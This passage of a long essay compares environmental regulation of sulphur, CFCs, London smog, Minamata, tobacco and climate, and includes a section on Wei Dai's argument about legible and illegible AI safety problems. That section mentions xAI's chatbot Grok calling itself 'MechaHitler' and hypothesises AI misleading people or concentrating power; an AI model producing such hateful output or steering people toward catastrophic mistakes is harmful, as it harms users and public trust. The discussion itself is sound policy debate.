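Cutting emissions by 100,000 tonnes in country A, which is nearby, costs $60 million and lowers deposition in the square by 0.3 grams. The same cut in country B, which is farther away, costs $30 million and lowers deposition by 0.1 grams. The whole reduction would therefore cost $180 million in country A and $270 million in country B, even though each tonne cut in country B costs half as much. RAINS made this comparison for all the countries and squares together.

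The Oslo protocol of 1994 replaced the flat cut with a separate limit for each country. By 2000 Germany had to cut its emissions by 83 per cent from the 1980 level and Sweden by 80 per cent, while Greece only had to avoid an increase. Britain would not accept the deep cut that the model indicated for 2000, and agreed instead to cut 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010.

Critical loads helped negotiators set these limits, but each government was still accountable for the tonnes of sulphur its country emitted. No court or inspector could have held one government responsible for a lake that received acid from a dozen countries.

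European sulphur emissions fell substantially in the following years. The protocol was only partly responsible, because heavy industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed and British electricity companies were switching from coal to gas.

### What makes a control variable usable

The quantity that a rule limits is its control variable. The ozone and sulphur agreements suggest five tests for a good one.

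- **A close link to harm.** If the quantity falls, the damage should fall too. Weighted tonnes of CFCs pass this test more easily than plain tonnes, and the flat sulphur cut did badly on it.
- **Few places to count.** A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and large power stations released much of Europe's sulphur. America's millions of private wells fail this test.
- **Cheap checks.** An inspector can estimate a power station's sulphur from the fuel it buys. CFCs also allow an independent check, because scientists can measure them in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, although governments were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.
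- **Resistance to gaming.** Companies should not be able to meet the limit without reducing the harm. When regulators limited sulphur in the air near power stations, some operators built taller chimneys, which spread the acid over a wider area.
- **Room to choose.** Under a national sulphur limit, a government can require cleaner coal, chimney filters or a switch to gas. The Montreal Protocol let countries with small CFC industries transfer production among themselves, and let the members of the European Community meet their consumption limit jointly.

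A variable may do well on one test and badly on another. Acid damage to a lake is the most direct measure of harm a regulator can use, but it is slow to appear, expensive to measure and nearly impossible to attribute to a particular source. The Oslo negotiators therefore used a complicated scientific model to choose the limits and a simple quantity to enforce them. This compromise worked only because governments trusted the model enough to negotiate over its results.

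### Countable hazards that governments neglect

Carbon dioxide passes most of the five tests. Officials can calculate fossil fuel emissions fairly accurately from the amounts of coal, oil and gas burned. The Kyoto negotiators copied Montreal's approach by combining several greenhouse gases in a single total, weighted by their warming effect. World emissions kept rising anyway, so a good unit is not enough for effective action.

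A sophisticated unit isn't necessary either. American agencies banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without weighting one gas against another.

Governments may also measure a hazard because they have already decided to act on it. European governments supported the work on critical loads because they were already negotiating about sulphur and wanted a better basis for the next agreement. Historians will therefore find good measurements behind most successful treaties, whether or not governments acted because of them.

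The evidence better supports the more modest claim that, with a usable control variable, governments that already want to act can make precise promises and check whether others keep them. This matters more for a treaty than for a domestic ban, because a government that cannot check on its rivals has less reason to accept costs itself.

### What a measure leaves out

The German spruce forests eventually suffered because the foresters' tables left out the soil and wildlife that the trees depended on. The first crop grew well partly because it used up soil that the old mixed forest had built. When foresters cleared dead wood and undergrowth, they also removed the habitat of many insects, birds and other animals that helped renew the soil. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent within two or three generations of trees.

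The damage to the forests took about a century to show clearly. Foresters then put up nesting boxes for birds and brought in ant colonies, but kept planting a single species. Villagers were harmed much sooner, when they lost grazing, firewood and medicines that had never appeared in the revenue figures.

Ozone-depletion potential also leaves out a gas's effect on the climate. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so have an ozone-depletion potential of practically zero, but are powerful greenhouse gases. The negotiators of 1987 knew that the gases they were limiting could affect the climate, and mentioned it in the treaty's preamble, but did not include it in the weights. Governments agreed to limit HFCs under the Protocol only in 2016, and had to weight them by their warming effect instead.

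Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, makes the more basic objection that politics settles what counts as a valid measure. In her view, experts, officials and courts decide which evidence is good enough while also arguing over who should have to act. If she is right, legibility cannot be a wholly independent cause of a decision, because the same political struggle helped make the hazard legible.

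The Montreal Protocol offers some support for her view. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, the parties can change a gas's ozone-depletion potential after an expert assessment. They must first seek consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can set a new value that binds every party, provided that this majority accounts for at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1995 the parties lowered the value for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6.

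Chemistry still limits what governments can do. A vote to give CFC-11 an ozone-depletion potential of zero would have no scientific basis, and every delegation would know it. The plan to close 60 per cent of the acid-rain gap left much more to politics, because soil science could show how large the gap was but not how much of it governments should pay to close.

People with power have long understood that they can benefit from controlling how things are measured. Scott describes feudal lords who found it hard to raise customary dues openly because peasants would see this as a breach of tradition. A lord could get much the same result by lending peasants grain in a smaller basket.

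### AI problems that leaders do not recognise

Writers on AI safety also call some problems legible, but in a looser sense. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, uses the word for problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand, whether or not anyone can count them. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) assumes that leaders are unlikely to release a system, or allow others to, while they can see that a legible problem remains unsolved. One such problem is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. Leaders may release a system despite an illegible problem because they don't understand the problem or have never thought of it.

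Illegible problems are hard to illustrate because many readers will not accept that an example is a real problem. Dai lists several in a follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that advanced AI may be poor at philosophy and lead people into catastrophic mistakes. Another is that AI may make it much easier for large organisations to coordinate, which would concentrate wealth and power.

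Dai argues that solving the legible problems can make matters worse. Suppose leaders will release a very powerful system as soon as researchers have solved every problem the leaders recognise. They recognise one problem, which will take five years to solve, but not a second, which will take eight. They release the system in year five, three years too early. If extra researchers solve the first problem in two years, the leaders release it six years too early. If someone convinces the leaders that the second problem is real, they wait until year eight. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value, whereas making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

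The argument fails if leaders would go ahead despite a problem they understood. A commenter on the post doubted Dai's premise, calling it the "halt assumption". In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they knew it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

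One contract is weak evidence, because an offensive chatbot is very different from a system that nobody can control. But if the commenters are right, solving the familiar problems would not make the release earlier, and explaining the obscure ones would not delay it. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever safety problems hold up a release.

Other critics accepted that leaders might sometimes stop, but questioned the advice to avoid legible problems. Once researchers can demonstrate a problem in a working model, they can test solutions much more easily, and leaders are most likely to take the problem seriously. The problem may therefore become legible just as work on it becomes most productive. Dai mentions a related argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that solving current models' problems can teach researchers what they need for harder ones later.

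Legibility also depends on the audience. One commenter pointed out that people who study AI risk already understand dangers that most voters and officials do not. The commenter thought society would not let companies try to build AI with general human-level abilities if the median voter understood those dangers as well as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, probably does. If that is right, explaining known risks to the public could matter more than finding new ones.

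Officials would still need legibility in Scott's sense. A minister who understood that AI could concentrate power would have to decide whose power to limit and how to measure it. A rule based on something easier to count, such as the computation used to train a model, might not reduce that danger.

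## Whether action needs scientific consensus or a shock

Officials may measure a hazard for decades without acting on it. Scientists and diplomats often say that governments act once experts agree, while some political scientists think governments more often need a shock. Both sides cite the ozone treaty as evidence.

### Grundmann's case against consensus

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann has argued for more than twenty years that the history of ozone contradicts the view that action needs scientific consensus. In *Ozone and climate* (2006), he writes that governments adopted ambitious ozone rules while the science was uncertain, but made much more modest promises on climate change despite a broad scientific consensus.

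The American spray-can ban rested on a hypothesis and model calculations, which manufacturers dismissed as "pure theory", and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Climate scientists, by contrast, have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958. The IPCC's first report implied that emissions would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to stabilise the climate, but industrial countries promised cuts of about 5 per cent at Kyoto.

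Grundmann's own explanation is that ozone had better campaigners. Sherwood Rowland lectured in town after town and openly called for bans. James Lovelock, who had opposed CFC regulation, told Grundmann that Rowland's campaigning was no way to do science, but that politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously without it. American officials constantly briefed the press to raise expectations of a treaty. American environmentalists campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

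Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, argues that after governments set up the IPCC, climate scientists kept to the agreed text and left public argument to the sceptics, so the pursuit of consensus did some harm. The paper supports this with counts of newspaper stories around four climate conferences. The *New York Times* ran 83 stories, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in Germany, where the government was keener on emissions cuts, ran 158. But two of the four conferences took place in Germany, which may explain part of the gap. Around the Kyoto conference, the American paper ran 53 stories and the German one 50, yet the US Senate remained hostile to the treaty. The counts are weak evidence that press attention leads governments to act, and Grundmann calls the lesson about the IPCC speculative.

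Grundmann's position has also shifted. The 2002 paper rejects the popular idea that ozone was a simple problem and climate a complex one. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) comes close to accepting it. It describes ozone depletion as a "tame" problem, with a recognisable solution, and climate change as a "wicked" one, which governments can manage but never finish solving. If the later paper is right, climate policy may have been weak because the problem was harder, and scientific consensus may still have helped. But the comparison between ozone and climate does refute the claim that governments need full scientific agreement before they can adopt strict rules.

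### Three kinds of agreement

Defenders of consensus reply that by 1987 experts agreed on enough to justify action. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, testimony to a US Senate committee, the former negotiator Benedick (2005) called international scientific consensus "essential", but also said that the case for controls had rested on "unproven scientific theories". According to Benedick, thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the few available measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down.

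The two statements are compatible if they refer to different questions. Experts may agree on

- the mechanism, or how the hazard causes harm;
- the size of the harm, and when it will come;
- what to do about it.

In 1987 nearly all atmospheric scientists accepted that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. They agreed much less about the size of the loss, as the National Academy of Sciences' changing estimates had shown. They also agreed that cutting CFCs early would do more good than cutting them later, but left the size of the cut to the negotiators.

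Experts agree strongly about the mechanism of climate change but are less certain about the size of the warming. In 2013 the IPCC judged that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by between 1.5 and 4.5°C, a range it narrowed to between 2.5 and 4°C in 2021. People disagree most about the remedy. In a 2018 paper, Grundmann lists twelve proposals, including nuclear power, carbon taxes, vegan diets and the abolition of capitalism, and points out that many contradict one another. The "broad consensus" on climate therefore applies much more to the mechanism than to the remedy. Ozone negotiators had a narrower choice, because the main option was to cut production of a few chemicals.

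How much scientific agreement a government needs before it acts also depends on the law. In 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. Officials did not have to prove that damage had occurred. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a legal petition with forcing the EPA to draw up an ozone plan long before the science was certain. Ralph Cicerone told Congress that if a model could be wrong by a factor of two, the problem might be half as bad as predicted, but it might equally be twice as bad.

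A weakness of this reply is that anyone can say, after a treaty succeeds, that experts had agreed on enough. Scientists already accepted the basic chemistry in 1982, when American regulation had stalled, so something besides agreement on the mechanism must have changed by 1987.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why officials suddenly take up some subjects after ignoring them for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon conducted 247 interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. They described a process with much less order than the linear model, in which three streams run largely independently:

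- problems, which officials notice through statistics, complaints or disasters;
- policies, the proposals that specialists keep developing and promoting whether or not anyone in power is interested;
- politics, including elections, changes of minister and the public mood.

A policy window opens when a change in the first or third stream gives people a chance to join all three. Suppose engineers have spent ten years asking for yearly bridge inspections, and then a bridge collapses a month after voters elect a government that promised to repair the roads. An engineer who knows the new minister can present the old proposal as the answer to the collapse, and it may become law within a year. If nobody had a proposal ready, the minister would probably order an inquiry, and by the time the inquiry reported, the public would be worrying about something else.

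*After Disaster* (1997), by Thomas Birkland, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests worse harm to come, is concentrated on a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Oil spills fit this definition well. Congress had argued about liability for spills since the mid-1970s without passing a comprehensive law. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

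Large events do not always have this effect. Birkland found that earthquakes prompted more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of specialists, and after them Congress talked mostly about relief. A shock therefore seems to work best when experts have already agreed on something to do. The two views are closer than they first appear, though they still differ on what was missing in the years of inaction.

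### What the ozone hole did

Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol said that they deliberately left the ozone hole out of the negotiations. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) found that government records and many interviews support them. The American delegation feared that the whole negotiation could collapse if the case for controls relied on the hole and someone then found a natural cause for it. In the popular history, however, the hole was the shock that led to the agreement. ADST, an American organisation that collects diplomats' recollections, writes that scientists' concern over the hole "spurred countries" to agree on the Protocol.

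In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin proposed a way to reconcile the two accounts. Negotiators formally set the ozone hole aside, but it created "a sense of crisis" that changed how they understood the risk. Until 1985 they had been discussing a gradual thinning of a few per cent over many decades. Now they knew that a large part of the ozone over a whole continent could disappear without any model having predicted it. Uncertainty, previously an argument for waiting, became an argument for caution. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book, contrasts this attention to framing and interpretation with the epistemic-community approach, which Litfin considers incomplete.

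There is some direct evidence that the ozone hole came up informally in the negotiations. Robert Watson, the NASA chemist who led the international ozone assessments, showed British scientists the new satellite maps at the American embassy in London in October 1985. A delegate recalled that Watson also showed pictures of the hole at the start of the Montreal talks, and compared this to a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. NASA had coloured the maps so that low ozone values looked like a hole with a clear edge, and television stations in several countries broadcast animated versions.

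Grevsmühl and Briday concede that nobody can measure how much these pictures mattered. Only a handful circulated before the treaty, and the press covered ozone less than subjects such as the Chernobyl accident. A delegate's memory of seeing a map does not show that the map changed a government's instructions. The United States and several allies were asking for controls before the discovery, and the European Community kept resisting deep cuts for more than a year after the pictures appeared. But a coalition of some 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986. Benedick attributes this to growing scientific consensus. Grundmann thinks the hole persuaded DuPont, while the 2018 paper stresses the companies' wish to put European rivals under the same rules.

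The hole also fits Birkland's definition badly. Ozone over Halley Bay had been falling for years before scientists discovered the hole, few people lived under it, and the public heard about it months after the scientists did.

A poll casts further doubt on the popular history, in which frightened voters forced their leaders to act. Roger Pielke Jr. reports in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth of 28 environmental problems in a survey from December 1987 and January 1988. Fewer than half expressed serious concern, and more people worried about farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Pielke concludes that strong action does not require an alarmed public. The interviews took place after governments had signed the treaty, which may have reassured some people, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the popular history. It does not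 count against Litfin, whose argument concerns the people in the negotiations.

An American decision in 1992 is a clearer example of a scare leading politicians to act. Early that year, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the alarm, recounts that the Senate voted 96 to 0 to end CFCs faster, and that President Bush then moved the deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. The predicted hole did not open. The government had already agreed in London to end CFC production, so the warning probably affected only the date.

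### London, 1952

The London smog of 1952 was a shock. On 5 December cold, still air trapped the smoke from millions of coal fires over the city, and the smog lasted until 9 December. Buses stopped running, and a theatre abandoned an opera because fog had filled the auditorium. Officials soon calculated that about 4,000 more people had died than normal. Deaths stayed high through the winter, and the Ministry of Health attributed this to influenza. In 2001 Michelle Bell and Devra Davis reanalysed the deaths and estimated the total excess at about 12,000.

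Doctors already knew that smoky fogs killed people. Campaigners had been asking for smokeless zones since the 1930s, and Coventry and Manchester had created small ones. Scientists had not settled whether soot, sulphur dioxide or the two together caused most of the harm, but this mattered little for the remedy because both came from burning coal.

Ministers still tried to avoid legislating. In January 1953 Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, told Parliament he was not satisfied that further general legislation was needed. Under pressure from members of Parliament and the press, the government appointed a committee under Hugh Beaver, an engineer and industrialist. Its final report, in November 1954, recommended controls on household as well as factory smoke. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, introduced his own bill after the report and withdrew it when the government promised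 one. The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956. It let councils create smoke control areas and helped householders pay for new fireplaces.

All three of Kingdon's streams appear here. The deaths were the problem, the smokeless zones were a policy, and Nabarro provided much of the political pressure. The long delay shows how much work remained after the shock. A smoky fog in 1948 had also killed several hundred Londoners without leading to a national law. Those who think shocks cause governments to act can answer that it was too small, but they would need to say in advance how large a disaster has to be to prompt action.

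### Minamata, 1956

In the same year as the Clean Air Act, doctors in Minamata, a town in southern Japan, reported a disease that damaged the nervous system. Patients lost their sight, speech and control of their limbs, and some died within weeks. Cats in the fishing villages had been having convulsions and falling into the sea. The harm was severe, easy to see and concentrated in one place.

By November 1956 researchers at Kumamoto University suspected that patients had eaten fish contaminated with a heavy metal. The likely source was Chisso's chemical factory, which discharged its waste into Minamata Bay. In 1957 the prefecture asked whether it could use food-safety law to ban the sale of fish from the bay. The Ministry of Health answered that it could not, because there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish there were poisonous, a standard no laboratory could have met.

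In July 1959 the university team identified organic mercury as the poison. A few months later Hajime Hosokawa, the director of Chisso's hospital, fed factory waste to a cat, which developed the disease. The company kept the result secret. In November an advisory committee told the health minister that organic mercury was the main cause, and the ministry dissolved the committee. Industry-backed scientists proposed other explanations, including wartime explosives dumped in the bay and amines from rotting fish.

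Chisso continued the mercury-producing process until May 1968. The government named the company as the cause that September, twelve years after the first official report and three years after a second outbreak, near another company's factory in Niigata. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held that the national and prefectural governments were liable for failing to stop the pollution after the end of 1959.

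Minamata counts against both simple views, because neither visible suffering in 1956 nor good evidence of the cause in 1959 led to a rule. The victims were mostly poor fishing families who lived far from Tokyo, while Chisso was the town's largest employer and made an ingredient that the growing plastics industry needed. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream was missing, and in Birkland's, the families had no organised specialists with access to national officials.

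### How companies manufactured doubt

The officials who answered the prefecture in 1957 may simply have been cautious, but the American tobacco companies deliberately tried to prolong caution. Epidemiologists published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, and in late 1953 newspapers reported that tar from cigarettes produced tumours in mice. That December the heads of the largest companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said that scientists disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and promised to pay for research.

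The tobacco companies funded real science, much of it on other possible causes of disease, such as heredity. Their spokesmen could then point to unanswered questions and ask for more study before any regulation. When studies of large groups showed that heavy smokers were over twenty times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer, the companies replied that statistics could not prove causation and asked exactly how smoke turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one. Researchers first showed in 1996 how a chemical in smoke damages a specific cancer-related gene in lung cells.

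Opponents of regulation could exploit the difference between agreement on how a hazard works and agreement on how much harm it does. With CFCs, scientists understood the chemistry well but could not say how much ozone the world would lose. With cigarettes, they could measure the harm but were missing details of the mechanism. Opponents could always choose the less certain part and claim that officials needed it settled before they could act. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, later made public through lawsuits, that "Doubt is our product". In 2006 an American federal judge found that the tobacco companies had defrauded the public for decades.

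A demand for evidence can also be honest. In June 1975 DuPont promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It then insisted for years that no such evidence existed. But as Grundmann observes, the promise also bound the company, which announced in 1988 that it would leave the CFC business. Tobacco companies, by contrast, kept raising new questions. A regulator can try to judge whether a company's demand is honest by asking it to state beforehand which result would change its position.

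Manufactured doubt can slow a decision only if officials accept that they need certainty before they act. In the 1990s, groups such as the Global Climate Coalition and the American Petroleum Institute paid scientists who disputed the IPCC's findings, according to Grundmann. Each time the panel answered one of their objections with a stronger statement, it also reinforced the idea that governments needed proof before acting.

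### Climate change had a shock too

Grundmann's 2018 paper attributes the weakness of climate policy partly to the lack of a single focusing device. Campaigners have used floods, droughts and polar bears, but none surprised people the way the ozone hole did.

For climate change, the summer of 1988 comes closest to a shock. During a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate hearing that warming had been detected and "is changing our climate now". Senator Tim Wirth had arranged the hearing with the weather in mind. Media coverage of climate change rose sharply, and governments created the IPCC in November and signed a climate convention in 1992, but the convention contained no binding emissions cuts. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had gained attention before there was a policy that could reduce emissions at a cost the Senate would accept.

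A disaster also has to look like the result of the hazard. People could see the smoke in London in 1952. A single drought might have happened without climate change, and scientists long avoided attributing particular weather events to it. They can now often estimate how much warming raised the odds of a heatwave, but a change in odds is harder to explain in a headline. People in different countries may also interpret the same event differently. Grundmann notes that British newspapers routinely linked extreme weather to climate change around 2000, while a study of American coverage found no such pattern.

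### The order of events

The table sets the cases side by side. "Agreement" refers to what most experts accepted before the decision.

| Case | Agreement | Shock | Action | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American spray-can ban | CFCs could destroy ozone; amount disputed | None | Ban in 1978 | Partial agreement, action |
| Montreal Protocol | Basic chemistry; cause of the hole and size of loss disputed | Ozone hole, 1985 | CFCs to fall by half, 1987 | Partial agreement, shock, action, fuller agreement |
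| London smog | Coal smoke kills; most harmful part disputed | December 1952 | Clean Air Act, 1956 | Partial agreement, shock, action |
| Minamata | Organic mercury in fish, from 1959 | Outbreak, 1956 | Government names the cause in 1968, after the process ends | Shock, agreement, long delay |
| Smoking in the United States | Smoking causes lung cancer; full mechanism unknown | None | Warning labels from 1966, broadcast advertising ban from 1971 | Agreement, limited action |
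| Climate change | Mechanism; size and remedy disputed | Drought and heat of 1988, many disasters since | Convention in 1992, modest binding cuts in 1997 | Shock, fuller agreement, weak action |

Full scientific agreement did not come before strong action in any of these cases, and two of the three that produced strong rules involved a shock. In all three, though, experts already had a plausible explanation of the cause and some idea of what to restrict. The spray-can ban shows that a government can act without a shock when the remedy is cheap. Minamata and climate change show that a shock and agreement on the cause may not be enough, even together.

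Historians chose these cases because something memorable happened in them. They are much less likely to have written about hazards that frightened nobody and divided the experts, so the table cannot show how often each combination of consensus and shock fails to lead to government action.

### Studies of many regimes

Two research projects tried to look beyond famous cases by scoring many international regimes, or sets of agreed rules. Miles, Underdal and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, compared 14 regimes, two of which concerned satellites and nuclear weapons rather than the environment. They split the regimes by part and period into 37 usable cases and scored each on how well people understood the problem, how far countries' interests clashed, and how able the regime was to solve the problem. The second project, the International Regimes Database, covered 23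 regimes divided into 92 elements. Two experts scored most elements separately, producing 172 sets of scores.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, analysed both sets of data with the same methods. Regimes did worse when the problem was poorly understood. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, uncertainty's correlation with improved behaviour averaged −0.36 in the first project, after allowing for other factors one at a time, and its correlation with compliance averaged −0.30 in the second. Its correlation with solving the problem itself was −0.31 in the first project and −0.20 in the second.

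The researchers also looked for combinations of conditions that regularly went with success. Good knowledge of the problem was part of all but one of the successful combinations in the first project and every one in the second. It was never enough alone, and many regimes failed despite it. Uncertainty did most damage when countries' interests also clashed. In the 2002 study, the estimated odds of a major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 for a capable regime with a fairly well understood problem and compatible interests, and 1 to 8 for a weak regime with the opposite conditions. Because all three conditions differ between the two cases, these odds do not isolate the effect of knowledge.

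These results favour the experts' side, but they concern how well regimes worked once governments had created them, not what led governments to act. Both projects left out hazards on which governments never reached any agreement. Knowledge may also be a result of success, since Breitmeier and colleagues found that many regimes themselves improved understanding of the problem, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels did. Neither project's main model included sudden events, so the results do not show whether shocks matter more than knowledge.

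### Evidence that would settle the question

A better test would start from a list of hazards that experts had raised, including those that governments ignored. For each hazard, researchers would record when experts agreed on its mechanism, size and remedy, when any shock occurred, and when each government acted. They would have to define "consensus" and "shock" first, so that nobody could decide after a law had passed that the agreement had been sufficient or the disaster large enough. Mitchell (2002) recommends breaking regimes into parts and collecting data for each country and year, which would give many more observations than a list of treaties.

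Accidents are useful for comparison because their timing depends little on the state of the science. Suppose twenty countries have similar chemical plants and the same expert advice, and five of them suffer an explosion. If those five tighten their rules within two years and the rest do not, the explosions prompted the change. If all twenty tighten their rules soon after a new assessment, whether or not they had an explosion, scientific agreement looks more important. Researchers could also see whether explosions have less effect in countries where engineers had no proposal ready, as Kingdon and Birkland would expect.

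For ozone, the best remaining evidence would be the instructions that European governments sent their delegations between 1985 and 1987, because officials who changed their position may have recorded why. If they cited the ozone hole, Litfin's account would be much stronger. If they cited the models, their own manufacturers or pressure from Washington, the hole probably mattered less than the people who saw the pictures remember.

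## Whether substitutes come before rules or after them

The American government could ban most CFC spray cans in 1978 partly because pumps and other propellants already did the same job. CFCs in refrigerators were harder to ban because nobody sold a safe gas that could directly replace them. Scholars disagree about whether companies found such replacements before governments acted or because governments acted.

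Pielke argued in Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* that progress on alternatives made each political step easier. DuPont identified the gas HFC-134a as a replacement for its main refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, seven years before the treaty. On this view, DuPont backed rules because it saw a market for a new product. The essay suggests that climate policy should also put technology first.

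Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that rules came before substitutes. Parson credits the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals to the innovations that followed the treaty and the tighter limits those innovations allowed. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes the treaty as a signal that there would be money in alternatives. Stephen Andersen worked on replacements at the EPA and later helped run the treaty's technology panel.

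This dispute affects how governments should respond to any new hazard. If substitutes have to come first, a government should fund research and wait to regulate. But if companies develop substitutes only when they expect a rule, a government that waits for them may never regulate.

### DuPont's decisions

In the mid-1970s DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. When American companies took CFCs out of their spray cans, DuPont was left with spare capacity. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs then stayed flat for more than a decade, and the business made little money.

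DuPont started looking for replacement chemicals in the mid-1970s. In 1980 it reported that several were environmentally acceptable and suited some but not all uses of CFCs. It stopped paying for the research soon afterwards. The Academy's estimates of ozone loss were falling, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the replacements would have cost more than customers were willing to pay. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the replacements "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

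Other experts were pessimistic too. Parson describes two 1979 studies of how far the United States could cut its CFC use, whatever it spent. The Rand Corporation put the limit at 25 per cent, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50 per cent. Supporters of deeper cuts did not know enough about the industry to prove these estimates wrong.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise. That September DuPont publicly called for a treaty to limit emissions worldwide. It said it could sell alternatives in large quantities in roughly five years "if the necessary incentives were provided". The company needed that time to test the chemicals for toxicity, build factories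 and adapt customers' equipment.

The statement gave no price, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. Users could bear this increase more easily than it sounds. The EPA put the price of CFCs at about $1.50 a kilogram, so a refrigerator holding a fifth of a kilogram would contain 30 cents' worth. The same amount of a substitute at ten times the price would cost $3.

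The higher price also meant that DuPont needed a rule. The new chemicals would be more profitable than CFCs because only a few large companies could make them, but nobody would buy them while the cheaper CFCs remained on sale. DuPont also wanted the rule to bind its European rivals, which suspected DuPont of having made a secret breakthrough.

In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Historians often treat this as the turning point, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect decided in 1986 and was now only moving faster. It still had no replacement refrigerant ready. HFC-134a faced at least five more years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and a promising new solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont later announced that commercial production of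 HFC-134a would begin in Texas in 1990. In 1991 it set 1996 as the year it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont therefore had a candidate substitute long before the treaty but no product until after it. These dates fit well with Litfin's remark, quoted by Pielke, that substitutes needed regulation, while regulation needed only "the promise of substitutes". In a more recent essay, Pielke accepts that substitutes and regulation influenced each other.

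### What the patents show

If DuPont or a rival had been hiding a finished substitute, the company should have rushed to patent it once governments signed the treaty. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for such a rush. She counted how many American patents and scientific articles each year named any of the 14 chemicals that experts in the late 1980s considered the best candidates to replace CFCs.

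The counts were low and flat until 1987, then climbed steadily. To check whether chemical research was growing everywhere, Dugoua compared the candidates with industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone. Relative to those, patents rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A stricter method, which combined data on the comparison chemicals to match the candidates' record before 1987, gave increases of 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

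This increase in patents and articles is the best evidence against the idea that substitutes were already available. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the increase, which became statistically clear only in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles. By then scientists had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole and DuPont had pledged to stop making them. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for chemicals that were never used in consumer goods, so consumer pressure probably explains little of the increase. The patent data cannot show whether DuPont's 1986 promise made diplomats bolder.

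Dugoua's results are also relevant to Barrett's argument that a treaty will attract nearly every country only when there is little to gain from it. Barrett's model treats the cost of cutting emissions as fixed. If a modest but binding cut leads companies to find cheaper methods, the next cut will cost less, and governments can agree to limits that they would have refused at first.

### Users who did not wait

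Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and DuPont planned to sell them a replacement solvent. In January 1988, four months after the treaty, the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaner that worked as well. Other companies changed their soldering so the boards no longer needed cleaning. An environmental manager at a large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that the industry preferred to move at its own pace. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

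The order of events differed from one use to another.

| Use of CFCs | Main replacement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps, roll-ons | On sale before the American bans of 1978 |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22, then hydrocarbons | HCFC-22 already in production; American approval for this use in 1988 |
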